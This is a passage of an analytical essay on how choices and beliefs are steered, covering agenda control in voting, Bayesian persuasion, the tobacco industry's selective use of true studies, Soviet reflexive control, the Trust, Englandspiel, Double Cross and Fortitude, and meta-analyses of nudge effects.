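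If one pump could beat each of the others, it would win in any order, as long as members voted honestly. So the effect of the order depends on how common these cycles are. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) studied proposals that can vary in two or more respects, such as the amounts to spend on two programmes. He assumed that each member prefers whichever proposal is closest to their ideal. A chain of majority votes can then lead from any proposal to any other, unless there is one that no other can beat. Such a proposal almost never exists, because the members' ideals would have to balance around a single point in every direction.

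In an invented example, three members decide how many millions to spend on pumps and how many on training nurses to use them. Their ideal budgets, written as (pumps, training), are (2, 2), (8, 2) and (5, 8), and the existing budget is (5, 4). The table shows how far each proposal is from each member's ideal.

| Proposal | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Who prefers it to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
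| (5, 4) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | (existing budget) |
| (5, 1) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 7.0 | Members 1 and 2 |
| (0, 4) | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.4 | Members 1 and 3 |
| (11, 9) | 11.4 | 7.6 | 6.1 | Members 2 and 3 |

After three votes the committee is spending 20 million instead of 9 million, and all three members are further from their ideals than when they started. McKelvey extended the result to much more general preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). He also pointed out that a suitable agenda can reach virtually any proposal, including ones that everybody likes less than some alternative.

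Taken literally, this would make whoever controls the agenda almost all-powerful. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists the conditions for such power. The agenda setter must know every member's preferences and be free to propose any number of options in any order. The members must vote honestly and be willing to switch to a new option for even a tiny improvement.

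In the budget example, members 1 and 2 each gain only about 0.4 in the first vote. If they insisted on an improvement of at least 0.5 before changing the budget, the chain would never start. Parliamentary procedure in English-speaking countries also normally puts the existing policy into the voting last. The final vote would then be between (11, 9) and the existing policy, (5, 4), and the members would unanimously reject (11, 9). Under that rule, a chair can replace the existing policy only with one that a majority prefers to it.

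Feld and colleagues also show that moving a committee away from the centre of its members' views is much harder than moving it towards the centre. Moving it away usually takes an impractically long agenda, or proposals that jump wildly back and forth, as the budgets above do. The chair has less room to steer the outcome when the members' ideals are more nearly balanced around a centre. So an agenda-setter probably has more power over a badly divided committee than over one whose members mostly want similar things.

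Voting on the existing policy last does little to protect voters if that policy is terrible. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies a budget that voters can only approve or defeat. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend 50 million and prefers budgets closer to that figure. If defeat would leave 40 million, she will accept anything up to 60. If defeat would leave 10 million, she will accept anything up to 90. The proposer can therefore get a budget 30 million larger by making the fallback worse, even if voters can see it happening.

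### How a flying club chose its aircraft

Levine and Plott (1975) tried this on a real flying club that had to decide which aircraft to buy. They designed the agenda to produce a particular result, and the club chose it. Members voted between *sets* of options, rather than between single options as in the pump example. Voting between sets gives a designer some power even when there is no cycle.

Suppose a club has five members, with these invented preferences:

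- Two members like two-seaters best, then four-seaters, then six-seaters.
- Two members like six-seaters best, then four-seaters, then two-seaters.
- One member likes four-seaters best, then two-seaters, then six-seaters.

Four-seaters would beat either alternative by three votes to two. But the chair could open with either of two sensible-sounding questions. If the chair asks, "Do we want four-seaters or something else?", and members vote for the side that includes their favourite, four-seaters lose by four to one. Two-seaters then beat six-seaters by three to two. If the chair asks, "Do we want two-seaters or something bigger?", the members vote for something bigger and then for four-seaters.

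The first question produces the chosen result only if members vote for the set that contains their favourite. Members who like two-seaters best might care more about avoiding six-seaters. They would then vote for four-seaters in the first round, and four-seaters would win. A designer usually can't know in advance how each member will choose between sets. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) dealt with this by assuming that each member follows one of several decision rules at random, which let them calculate the probability of each result.

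The club might have bought the same aircraft with any agenda, and nobody could rerun the meeting to find out. Levine and Plott therefore also ran several series of experiments, and concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". This supports the idea that an agenda can influence real people who are free to discuss what they want. McKelvey's theorem might suggest that a designer can get any result from any group, but their conclusion doesn't imply that.

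### An investigation that the judge knows is slanted

A committee could avoid all this by appointing one person to decide, since a person with consistent preferences has no cycles to exploit. But a designer could still try to influence what that person believes. Kamenica and Gentzkow ask how much influence is possible if the person knows exactly what the designer is doing and draws the right conclusions from it. Kamenica (2019) calls this Bayesian persuasion, after Bayes' rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

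The main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both kinds of error equally bad, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. Before any investigation, she and the prosecutor both put it at 30%. The prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which tests to run, whom to subpoena and what to ask the experts, but by law he must report whatever he finds. The judge knows which investigation he chose.

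Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows this, so when she sees an incriminating result, she correctly concludes that the chance of guilt is 50%, and she convicts. She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

| Investigation | Convictions out of 100 | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
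|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| One that reveals the truth | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 70 |

The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. Without it, she would acquit everyone and get 70 verdicts right. With it, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants but also 30 innocent ones, so she still gets 70 right. The prosecutor designed it that way because a more reliable investigation would produce fewer convictions. If it incriminated even one more innocent defendant, the chance of guilt after an incriminating result would fall to 30 in 61, which is below 50%, and she would acquit everyone.

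The same calculation works for other numbers. Correct reasoning requires only that the judge's beliefs *average out* to what she believed at the start. The prosecutor does best by making her certain of innocence in some cases and just willing to convict in all the others. If $p$ is the initial chance of guilt, $t$ is the chance at which she convicts (with $t$ larger than $p$), and $q$ is the share of defendants she convicts, then

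$$q \times t + (1-q) \times 0 = p, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{p}{t}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $t = 0.5$, this gives 0.6. If a defence lawyer designed the investigation instead, he could order one that reveals nothing, and the judge would acquit everyone. The steering effect is therefore 0.60, even though the judge believes nothing false and makes no mistakes.

This case is a problem for some philosophical accounts of manipulation. Robert Noggle's account requires a mistake, and the judge makes none. Daniel Susser and colleagues require the influence to be hidden, and she knows all about it. Michael Klenk's account could apply, because the prosecutor doesn't care whether his tests reveal any reasons to convict. The judge also responds to reasons, since she acquits whenever the result clears the defendant, and she could honestly say that she followed the evidence in every case.

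She could protect herself by committing in advance to a stricter standard than she wants, such as convicting only if the chance of guilt is at least 90%. The prosecutor would then do best by incriminating all 30 guilty defendants and about three innocent ones, and she would get about 97 verdicts right instead of 70. The rule is hard to keep, because if a case reaches her with a 70% chance of guilt, she will think that convicting is the better choice. A prosecutor who expects her to give in will go back to a less reliable investigation.

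The prosecutor's power also depends on commitment, meaning that he can't change the investigation or hide the result once he knows it. If he could announce "guilty" whenever he liked, the word would carry no information and the judge would acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow think the assumption is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Researchers must register clinical trials in advance if they want leading medical journals to consider them. Tobacco companies can commission third-party studies, limit how precise those studies will be, and then find the results hard to suppress. The prosecutor may even conceal results, as long as what he does say is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he ran, because she can draw conclusions from what he leaves out.

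When designers can't commit, the calculation still gives an upper limit on what they can gain. In this example, no prosecutor could get more than 60 convictions by controlling the information of a judge who reasons correctly. The theory assumes that the judge convicts when she could equally well acquit, but a real judge might not. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 60%, the prosecutor could still get 50 convictions.

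### A survey that leaves every voter worse off

The judge does no worse with the prosecutor's investigation than without it, but a group of voters may do worse. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows this with three voters, a proposal that needs two votes, and a politician who wants it to pass. Each voter gains 1.1 if the proposal turns out to favour them and loses 1 if it favours somebody else.

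Suppose three towns share a health board, which is voting on whether to build a clinic in whichever town has suitable ground. All three would pay for it, but only the town that gets it would benefit, and each is equally likely to be that town. Each town's expected loss is 0.3, so all three representatives would vote no. If a survey revealed the site before the vote, the other two towns would still vote no.

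The politician commissions a survey that names one town where the clinic can't go. Suppose it rules out the third town. The other two now each have an even chance of getting the clinic, so each expects to gain 0.05 on average and votes yes. Whichever town the survey rules out, the remaining two vote yes, so the clinic always goes ahead. Over 100 such votes, each town would gain 1.1 about 33 times and lose 1 about 67 times, leaving it about 30 worse off than if there had been no survey.

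Everyone sees the same accurate result, and everyone votes in their own interest. The politician gets her way because a different pair of towns can form the majority each time. This wouldn't work if the board required unanimity, because the town the survey rules out would always vote no.

Requiring more votes can also give voters better information, for much the same reason that a stricter standard helps the judge. The politician has to persuade more people, so she may have to commission a more revealing survey. Alonso and Câmara find that if voters agree about which circumstances make a proposal better or worse, and would agree on whether to approve it if they knew the truth, they all prefer unanimity to any other rule. Under simple majority rule, the politician's influence can leave even these voters worse off.

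Their recommendation doesn't cover every committee, because a unanimity rule gives each member a veto, and members with opposed interests may reject proposals that would have benefited most of them. Alonso and Câmara also assume that the voters have no information of their own, and a town whose engineer had already tested its soil would be harder to mislead.

### Choosing which true studies officials see

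The judge and the three towns know how the designer produced their information, but officials who receive a folder of studies usually don't know how it was put together. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) examine what a designer can achieve by choosing which real results to pass on. Their main case is the American tobacco industry, as the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe it in *Merchants of Doubt*.

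In December 1952, *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed cancer. The heads of six big tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, met that December, and agreed to use scientific research to counter such findings. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and put a prominent geneticist in charge. In 1954 the committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers, promoting favourable research and questioning the rest. The industry's own research had already linked smoking to health risks.

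The tobacco industry publicised independent studies that happened to help it. It also paid for research and published only the results it liked. Some of the research it supported was very good. Wilhelm Hueper, for example, showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, so the industry could point to asbestos whenever somebody blamed cigarettes.

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to test how well these methods could work. In the model, a group of scientists compares an old treatment, which succeeds half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. In each round, every scientist tries whichever treatment they think is better on a fixed number of patients, then revises their opinion based on their own results and those of the scientists they talk to. Policymakers, who do no research, start out sceptical about the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists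 and from a propagandist, who passes on every genuine result that makes the new treatment look worse than the old one, and nothing else.

Weatherall and colleagues ran most settings about 1,000 times and looked at the runs in which the scientists reached the correct conclusion. In many settings, the policymakers in those runs became almost certain of the wrong conclusion. All the scientists were honest, and all their results were available to anyone who asked.

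The propagandist relies on small studies often misleading by chance. If a treatment succeeds 60% of the time, about 17% of ten-patient trials will show it succeeding in fewer than half of the patients, compared with under 2% of hundred-patient trials. Suppose 20 scientists are testing this treatment, and officials think its true success rate is either 60% or 40%. How the officials' beliefs change then depends only on how many more successes than failures they hear about. Each success multiplies the odds that the true rate is 60% by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

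| Patients in each study | Average surplus of successes from each scientist an official consults | Average surplus of failures the propagandist can pass on | Scientists an official must consult to be drawn towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9.4 | 5 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.6 | 1 |

If each study has ten patients and an official consults four of the 20 scientists, she hears on average of 8 extra successes from them and 9.4 extra failures from the propagandist each round, so she gradually becomes convinced that the treatment doesn't work. With 40 scientists, the propagandist would have twice as much material, and the official would need to consult ten of them to outweigh it. More research can therefore make officials worse informed if they don't have time to read more of it.

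Some of the failures reach the policymaker twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues think this is realistic, because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially on policymakers who consulted many scientists, but the overall pattern was similar.

A propagandist who pays for research does best to make each study as small as possible. Suppose a treatment works 60% of the time, and a propagandist who wants it to look ineffective can pay for 1,000 patients. They could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the 400 or so failures, whereas one study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly produce nothing they wanted to publish. But publicising other people's research is cheaper and less risky than funding new studies, and it often works better when many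 scientists are doing small studies on a hard question.

Weatherall and colleagues describe their policymakers as updating rationally on the evidence. This is a bit generous, because the policymakers treat each result from the propagandist as if it were randomly selected. Suppose an official knows that 20 scientists each ran a ten-patient study, and that the propagandist forwards every unfavourable result. She should expect about three unfavourable results if the treatment works 60% of the time, and about 13 if it works 40% of the time. So if the propagandist sends her only three, she has good evidence that the treatment *works*.

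To reason this way, she needs to know how many studies there were and how the propagandist chose among them. She could find the number in a public register of trials, but she may not know how the studies were chosen, because a propagandist often looks like any other scientist and sometimes is one. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that officials could adjust for selective reporting, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources lead to lasting polarisation.

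We can't learn from the model what officials believed about smoking in the 1950s, or how much the pamphlet influenced them. Smoking was popular among doctors and legislators, and tobacco companies gave money to politicians, so regulation might have been slow even without the campaign. Weatherall and colleagues accept that modelling alone can't settle this, but they argue that the model and the historical record together give strong reasons to think the campaign was an important cause of the delay. That argument depends mostly on the historical record, since the model shows only that the method could have succeeded.

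### When someone with the opposite aim can respond

In all these cases only one designer controls the evidence. Suppose the judge also hears from a defence lawyer, and both lawyers can order any test for free. While she is uncertain, the lawyer she is leaning against has nothing to lose from another test, because it might change her mind. One side therefore has a reason to keep testing until she knows the truth. She then gets all 100 verdicts right, although neither lawyer cares about that.

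Competition can be relied on to produce more information only if each side can add to whatever the others reveal, as Gentzkow and Kamenica found in later work, published in 2017. A defence lawyer who can't afford a laboratory, for example, doesn't meet this condition.

Giving each side equal time isn't enough. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used the doctrine to insist on coverage for research that suited the industry. In another version of their model, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round, however many results each side has. The policymakers still moved towards the truth when the scientists did, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had reported everything.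 Balanced reporting never left them better informed than reporting two results at random.

Competitors can also share an interest in keeping something quiet. Two manufacturers competing to sell insulin pumps to a ministry might expose every weakness in each other's devices. But both would sell less if the ministry decided that injections work just as well, so neither has any reason to mention the studies that found no benefit from pumps.

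## Institutions whose every source was controlled by an adversary

The tobacco companies could only choose among results that other people might also find. A wartime enemy or a secret police force can sometimes go further and write nearly every report an institution receives from a particular country. The officers who received such reports still compared sources, argued and reached decisions they regarded as their own.

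### Passing the enemy its reasons

The Soviet mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre developed a theory of this, called reflexive control, in the 1960s. In his 1967 definition, quoted in Klarić and Mandić's *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control*, one party transfers "the grounds for decision-making" to another. Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, adds that the controller must hide which decision it wants and that the opponent must reach that decision independently. Reflexive control resembles what Robert Kane calls covert nonconstraining control, except that the controller manipulates an army's understanding of the situation rather than a child's desires.

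Soviet and Russian officers adapted the theory for war. One of them, Colonel S. Leonenko, wrote that commanders use a "filter" of concepts, knowledge and experience to separate true reports from false ones. The controller's main task is to find the filter's weak point. The controller also has to reason about the enemy's reasoning, and Leonenko graded how deeply each side does this.

Suppose army A wants to cross a river by one of two bridges, and army B has a single reserve unit, which can guard only one of them. The south bridge has the better road, but B's barracks are next to it.

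| A's degree of reflex | What A assumes about B | Where A expects the reserve | Where A attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because A ignores B | No expectation | South, for the road |
| 1 | B isn't thinking about A and stays in its barracks | South | North |
| 2 | B thinks A will simply take the better road | South | North |
| 3 | B thinks A will try to avoid the barracks | North | South |

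Thomas reports that the side with the higher degree of reflex has the better chance of winning, but the example suggests that A needs to be only one step ahead of B and that extra steps can hurt. If B never thinks about A and stays in its barracks, and A reasons to the third degree, A goes south and runs into the reserve.

So far A has only predicted what B will do. To control B, A could send engineers to repair the southern road at night and hide them just badly enough to be seen. B's scouts see the work, and its staff reason that nobody repairs a road they don't intend to use. B keeps its reserve in the south, and A crosses in the north. B's staff have reasoned well from something they really saw. But if they suspect that the repairs are a show, they can infer that A will attack in the north.

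### Weak evidence for a famous doctrine

Most reported successes of reflexive control are hard to verify. In October 1993, opponents of President Boris Yeltsin occupied the Russian parliament building. According to Thomas, the security services let protesters overrun a police communications post, then broadcast a fake conversation in which two officers discussed storming the building and killing "the Chechen", meaning the parliament's speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and another leader came out and told the crowd to seize a television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them.

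Thomas heard this from a lieutenant in the interior ministry. Even if the lieutenant had every detail right, the leaders of the uprising had a huge crowd outside and might have sent it to the television station anyway.

Thomas also notes that some Russians consider America's Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme of the 1980s, a classic use of reflexive control, because it drew the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. Claims that reflexive control works are hard to disprove if any expensive mistake by an opponent can count as a success.

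Saíz Lasheras (2025), in *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*, argues that Western analysts have exaggerated a modest theory into a master plan. He compares reflexive control to game theory, which can help model limited decisions but cannot steer a whole society, where a tiny change at the start can produce a completely different result. Some Russian critics think reflexive control is too abstract even for battle. His tone is polemical, but he also quotes a more sober report written for the Canadian military, *Russian reflexive control* by Giles, Sherr and Seaboyer (2018). In the quoted passage, they warn that it is easy to overestimate how well such campaigns work, and that the campaigns are fragile once the target knows what to look for. Kamphuis (2018) reports Giles's observation that the term is no longer current in Russian sources.

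In contrast to these cases, Russia's efforts to manipulate Ukraine around the February 2022 invasion failed. Jelmar de Kievit, a Dutch marine officer, looked for reflexive control in the months around the invasion in an article based on his bachelor thesis. Russian media called Ukraine's president a Nazi and a drug addict. Vladimir Putin published an essay on the unity of the two peoples and later appealed directly to Ukraine's army, while Russian generals contacted their Ukrainian counterparts. Hackers released a fake video of the president surrendering.

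Almost none of it worked. Civilians in the largely Russian-speaking south dug trenches, and the army had to turn volunteers away because it was short of weapons. The fake video was poorly made, and the president answered it almost immediately with a real one. De Kievit thinks Ukrainians had also become more alert after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Most importantly, Russia controlled only a few of Ukrainians' many sources, and its messages contradicted what they could see for themselves.

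De Kievit finds one partial success. Russian exercises and ship movements pointed towards the Donbas, in the east. Ukraine stationed its best units there, and Russian troops near Kyiv outnumbered the defenders twelve to one. But Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas for eight years and had good reasons to keep those units there anyway. He also counts the hacking of a satellite network as reflexive control, but cutting someone's communications doesn't give them a reason to make any particular decision.

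So the doctrine is weak evidence that anyone can steer an institution in this way. Three operations that historians have studied in some detail are much better evidence, and all three predate Lefebvre's theory.

### The Trust, 1921–1927

In 1921 the Soviet secret police arrested Alexander Yakushev, a former tsarist official with monarchist friends abroad, and persuaded him to work for them. They built a supposed underground movement, the Monarchist Organisation of Central Russia, around him and code-named it the Trust. Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin describe the operation in *The Mitrokhin Archive* (1999), which draws on notes Mitrokhin took from KGB files.

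Russian monarchists in exile had almost no way to learn what was happening at home. The Trust gave them couriers, safe houses, secret border crossings and regular reports. It also supplied intelligence to Poland, Estonia and other countries. Its envoys told the exiles that a coup was coming and that terrorist attacks would ruin the preparations. Many exiles decided to wait, and could think of this as their own strategy.

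Some of the exiles tried to check what they were told. In the winter of 1925–26 the monarchist politician Vasily Shulgin secretly crossed the border and toured Kiev, Moscow and Leningrad with guides from the Trust. He then wrote a book about the journey and, to protect his hosts, let them remove anything dangerous from the manuscript. Because the secret police ran the Trust, they were able to edit the exiles' best eyewitness account.

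The exiles had warnings. General Pyotr Wrangel, who had led the White army in its last campaign, was suspicious of the Trust. In 1924 the secret police used a similar fake organisation to lure the anti-Bolshevik leader Boris Savinkov back to Russia and arrest him. The next year Sidney Reilly, a former British agent, went to meet the Trust's leaders and never returned. The police staged a shooting at the Finnish border so that his disappearance would look like bad luck. According to Polish intelligence officers, their government asked the Trust for the Soviet mobilisation plan, received one, and judged it a forgery.

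The control ended in April 1927, when Eduard Opperput, one of its leading figures, fled to Finland and exposed the Trust. Historians still disagree about whether he defected or the police sent him. Once the exiles no longer had the Trust's advice, General Alexander Kutepov sent small groups across the border, and in June one of them bombed a Communist Party club in Leningrad. This suggests that the Trust had probably delayed such attacks. But the attacks achieved very little, and the exiles were too poor and divided to overthrow the Soviet government even if no one had deceived them.

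### Englandspiel, 1942–1944

Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) sent agents into occupied Europe to organise sabotage and resistance. M. R. D. Foot describes its worst disaster in *SOE in the Low Countries* (2001). In March 1942 the Germans arrested Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator, in The Hague. Major Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, wanted him to keep transmitting to London under German control.

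Lauwers agreed to transmit for the Germans because he trusted his *security check*. SOE had taught him to make a deliberate mistake at a fixed place in each message, so that its absence would show he had been caught. He convinced the Germans that his check was something else and left the real one out. SOE carried on as usual and announced that it was sending another agent.

The Germans met that agent when he landed. They met the next ones too, and used captured radios and codes to open more radio links, until Giskes was running over a dozen. He captured more than fifty agents sent by SOE, along with large quantities of weapons. The Germans killed most of the agents, many at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944.

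SOE's Dutch section believed that it was building a secret army. When staff noticed a missing security check, they blamed haste, poor training or bad reception. These explanations were plausible because free agents often forgot their checks, and London would have abandoned some of them if it had treated every omission as proof of capture. But the explanations became less convincing with each omission. Suppose free agents leave out the check in 30% of messages and captured agents in 90%, and London initially puts the chance of capture at 5%. After one omission, its estimate should rise to about 14%, and after five in a row to about 93%, if the omissions are independent. One careless agent might forget every time, but several agents in the same country are much less likely to do so.

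London had other warnings. Lauwers tried to work the letters of the word "caught" into his messages. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, recalled in his memoir *Between Silk and Cyanide* (1998) that agents elsewhere, often cold and frightened, regularly sent messages that nobody could decode, but his Dutch agents never did. He concluded that the Dutch agents were working in suspiciously comfortable conditions. Marks published this more than fifty years later, though, and may have remembered the pattern as clearer than it was.

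In August 1943 two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from their prison in the Netherlands. They reached Switzerland that November and reported what had happened. Giskes used one of his radio links to tell London that the two men were now working for the Gestapo, and the British locked them up when they arrived in Britain. But London had grown suspicious and stopped sending agents. On 1 April 1944 Giskes ended the operation with an uncoded message that mocked London for trying to do business in the Netherlands without him.

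Many Dutch people suspected that Britain had sacrificed the agents on purpose. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry after the war found mistakes rather than treachery, and Foot agreed.

What Giskes caused is fairly easy to separate from what would have happened anyway. SOE already wanted to send agents to the Netherlands before he arrested Lauwers, and the Germans would have caught some of them. But without Giskes, SOE wouldn't have dropped one agent after another at places where the Germans were waiting.

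### Double Cross

While Giskes was running SOE's agents, the British were running his service's agents in Britain. MI5 caught German spies as they arrived or recruited people the Germans trusted, and had them send reports that the British had approved. J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that supervised the reports, wrote in *The Double-Cross System* (1972) that the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

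The most successful of these double agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British code-named Garbo. With his MI5 case officer, he invented 27 sub-agents, and the Germans paid for the network. To German intelligence, reports from so many people must have looked like strong confirmation of one another. If five independent agents, each right 70% of the time, agree on a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that they are right are about 69 to 1. But if Pujol wrote all five reports, the other four add nothing to the first, and the value of the first as evidence depends on whether Pujol is honest.

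The Abwehr believed that it had built a productive network in a hostile country. It might have wondered why the British police never found radios that had been transmitting for years, and noticed how often good information came too late to use. In November 1942, for example, the British delayed Garbo's accurate warnings about the Allied landings in North Africa so that they reached his German controllers only after the landings. The Germans regretted the timing but praised his work.

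British codebreakers were reading the Abwehr's messages, so MI5 could see which reports the Germans believed and what they wanted to know next. The greatest danger came in spring 1944, when the Germans kidnapped Johann Jebsen, an Abwehr officer who was secretly helping the British and knew enough to expose some of their agents. He apparently didn't talk. Germany never discovered the system, and the control lasted until the German intelligence service ceased to exist.

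### What Fortitude changed

In 1944 the Allies used these agents to protect the invasion of Normandy. Their deception plan, Fortitude, had a northern part, which threatened Norway, and a more important southern part, for which they invented a large army group in south-east England under General George Patton, using false radio traffic and dummy landing craft. The Allies wanted the Germans to expect the main landing in the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, and, after the invasion, to believe that Normandy was a diversion and that Patton's army was still to come.

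On 9 June, three days after the Normandy landings, Garbo sent the Germans a long message saying that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would probably come at the Pas de Calais. An intelligence officer at the German high command noted that it confirmed what he and his colleagues already believed. The next day the Germans halted the 1st SS Panzer Division, which they had just ordered towards Normandy. Weeks later they still had around twenty divisions near the Pas de Calais, waiting for an army that didn't exist.

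Roger Hesketh, who helped run Fortitude and then wrote its internal history, thought that Garbo's message had halted the division. When the British showed Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel the message after the war, he said he was 99% certain it explained the change of plan. Michael Howard's official history, *Strategic Deception in the Second World War* (1990), also gives the deception a lot of credit.

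Later historians, including Craig Bickell and Mary Kathryn Barbier, have given Garbo's report less weight. The Germans had expected a landing in the Pas de Calais long before Fortitude because it offered the shortest crossing, the best air cover and the most direct route to Germany. Allied bombing had wrecked bridges and railways, so divisions couldn't have moved quickly to Normandy in any case. Other reports pointed the same way as Garbo's around the same time. Keitel was also a prisoner recalling a hectic week two years earlier, and his interrogators had just suggested an explanation to him.

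The sceptics are probably right about the months before the invasion, when Fortitude mostly confirmed what the Germans already thought. Their case is weaker for the weeks after it. Once a huge Allied force was ashore in Normandy, expecting a second landing made sense only if the Allies had enough troops left in Britain for one. The Germans thought they did, because years of false reports had inflated their count of Allied divisions. Fortitude helped keep the idea of a landing at the Pas de Calais plausible after events should have weakened it, though it doesn't seem to have given the Germans that idea.

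Suppose the Germans could have lived through that June 100 times. Perhaps they would have held back their reserves 60 times without Fortitude and 85 times with it, so Fortitude would have made the difference in about 25 cases. These figures are invented, and nobody can supply real ones, but much of the dispute is about whether the number without Fortitude was nearer to 20 or to 80. This measure differs slightly from the steering effect, which would compare Fortitude with an Allied attempt to make the Germans send everything to Normandy.

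An earlier operation, Starkey, suggests how much depended on what the Germans already believed. In the summer of 1943 the Allies used false reports, bombing and ship movements to threaten a landing near Boulogne, hoping to keep German divisions in France and draw the German air force into a battle. Starkey ended on 9 September, when a fleet sailed towards the French coast and turned back. The Germans, who had been moving divisions from France to Italy, hardly reacted. Allied bombing for the operation had killed hundreds of French civilians in the town of Le Portel.

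The British had double agents and broken codes in 1943 too, but they lacked a believable threat. They had too few troops and landing craft, the navy wouldn't risk its battleships, and the Germans could see that the Allies were busy in the Mediterranean. To fall for Starkey, the Germans had to believe something that looked unlikely, whereas with Fortitude they had to go on believing something that looked sensible. This also makes Fortitude's effect hard for historians to measure, because a deception that fits what its target already thinks is more likely to succeed, but the target is also more likely to have made the same decision without it.

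### Why nobody stopped believing

The designers of these three operations had plenty of feedback, though Soviet theorists claimed that reflexive control could work without it. MI5 read the Abwehr's messages, Giskes read London's replies, and the secret police met the exiles' envoys in person. If a story aroused suspicion, the designer could often repair it before the target acted, as Giskes did when he discredited the two men who had escaped.

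The people best placed to notice a problem also had the most to lose by reporting it. Garbo's controllers in Madrid owed much of their standing to him. If SOE's Dutch section had accepted that its radios were in German hands, it would have had to admit that it had no network and explain the deaths of many agents. The exiled monarchists needed contacts in Russia to raise money and to be taken seriously by foreign governments. Preferring the innocent explanation whenever something looked odd was enough to sustain the deception, so none of these people had to lie.

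These cases are a problem for the view that sound reasons make a choice free. The German high command responded to evidence. If its agents had all reported that Patton's army was sailing for Norway, it would probably have turned its attention there. It also fully endorsed its own motive, to defeat the invasion wherever it came. The same is broadly true of the exiles, and of SOE except when it dismissed the missing checks. Yet all three institutions would certainly have reversed some of their decisions if they had known who was writing their reports. Their confidence was almost worthless as evidence, because their adversaries had produced the successes on which they based it.

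A health ministry in peacetime can check what it is told much more easily. Its officials can telephone a hospital, read a newspaper or hire a second consultancy, whereas a German officer in 1944 couldn't visit Kent to look for Patton's army. Britain also stopped most foreign diplomats from sending uncensored messages before the invasion. All three designers benefited from a closed border and a target with few other sources. Russia's failure in 2022 suggests that deception is much harder when people can look for themselves.

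Historians also hear more about deceptions that worked. Their designers write memoirs and official histories, and Soviet writers turned the Trust into a novel and a television series. Suppose 20 out of 100 wartime deceptions succeed, and historians learn about 16 of those but only 8 of the 80 failures. They would know of 24 deceptions and find that two-thirds had worked, when the true figure was a fifth. Historians could also undercount successes, because the target of a perfect deception would never discover it. If Masterman had never published and the British files had stayed closed, German veterans might have gone on describing Garbo as one of their best agents.

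## How strongly arranged choices move people, and whether they notice

Wartime intelligence services had captured radios and closed borders, but someone arranging choices in peacetime often has little more than forms, reminders and the order of an agenda. A sceptic can point to hundreds of experiments suggesting that these tools barely change what people do. If reordering an agenda changes one vote in a hundred, the sceptic argues, it is an exaggeration to say that whoever wrote the agenda controls the committee, and worries about hidden steering apply to very few real decisions.

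### What happened to the average nudge

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled over 200 studies and found an average effect of $d = 0.43$. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Suppose half the customers in a cafeteria pick the healthy meal without a nudge. If people's inclinations follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 would raise that share to about 67%.

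Researchers are more likely to write up a study when the intervention worked, so published studies overstate the average effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), using a method that combines several models of selective publication. The average fell to 0.04, which would move the cafeteria figure from 50% to about 52%. It was 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022) and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

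Newer syntheses haven't restored support for the original figure. Hu and colleagues (2025) combined 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, their average effect was 0.27. It was 0.29 under one correction for publication bias but 0.004 under another, which may correct too much. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, which covers more than nudges, gives an adjusted average effect of 0.063 in its abstract (New Economics Papers, 2025). Another abstract in New Economics Papers covers efforts to get households and individuals to reduce their climate impact, and attributes the previously reported average benefit to publication bias.

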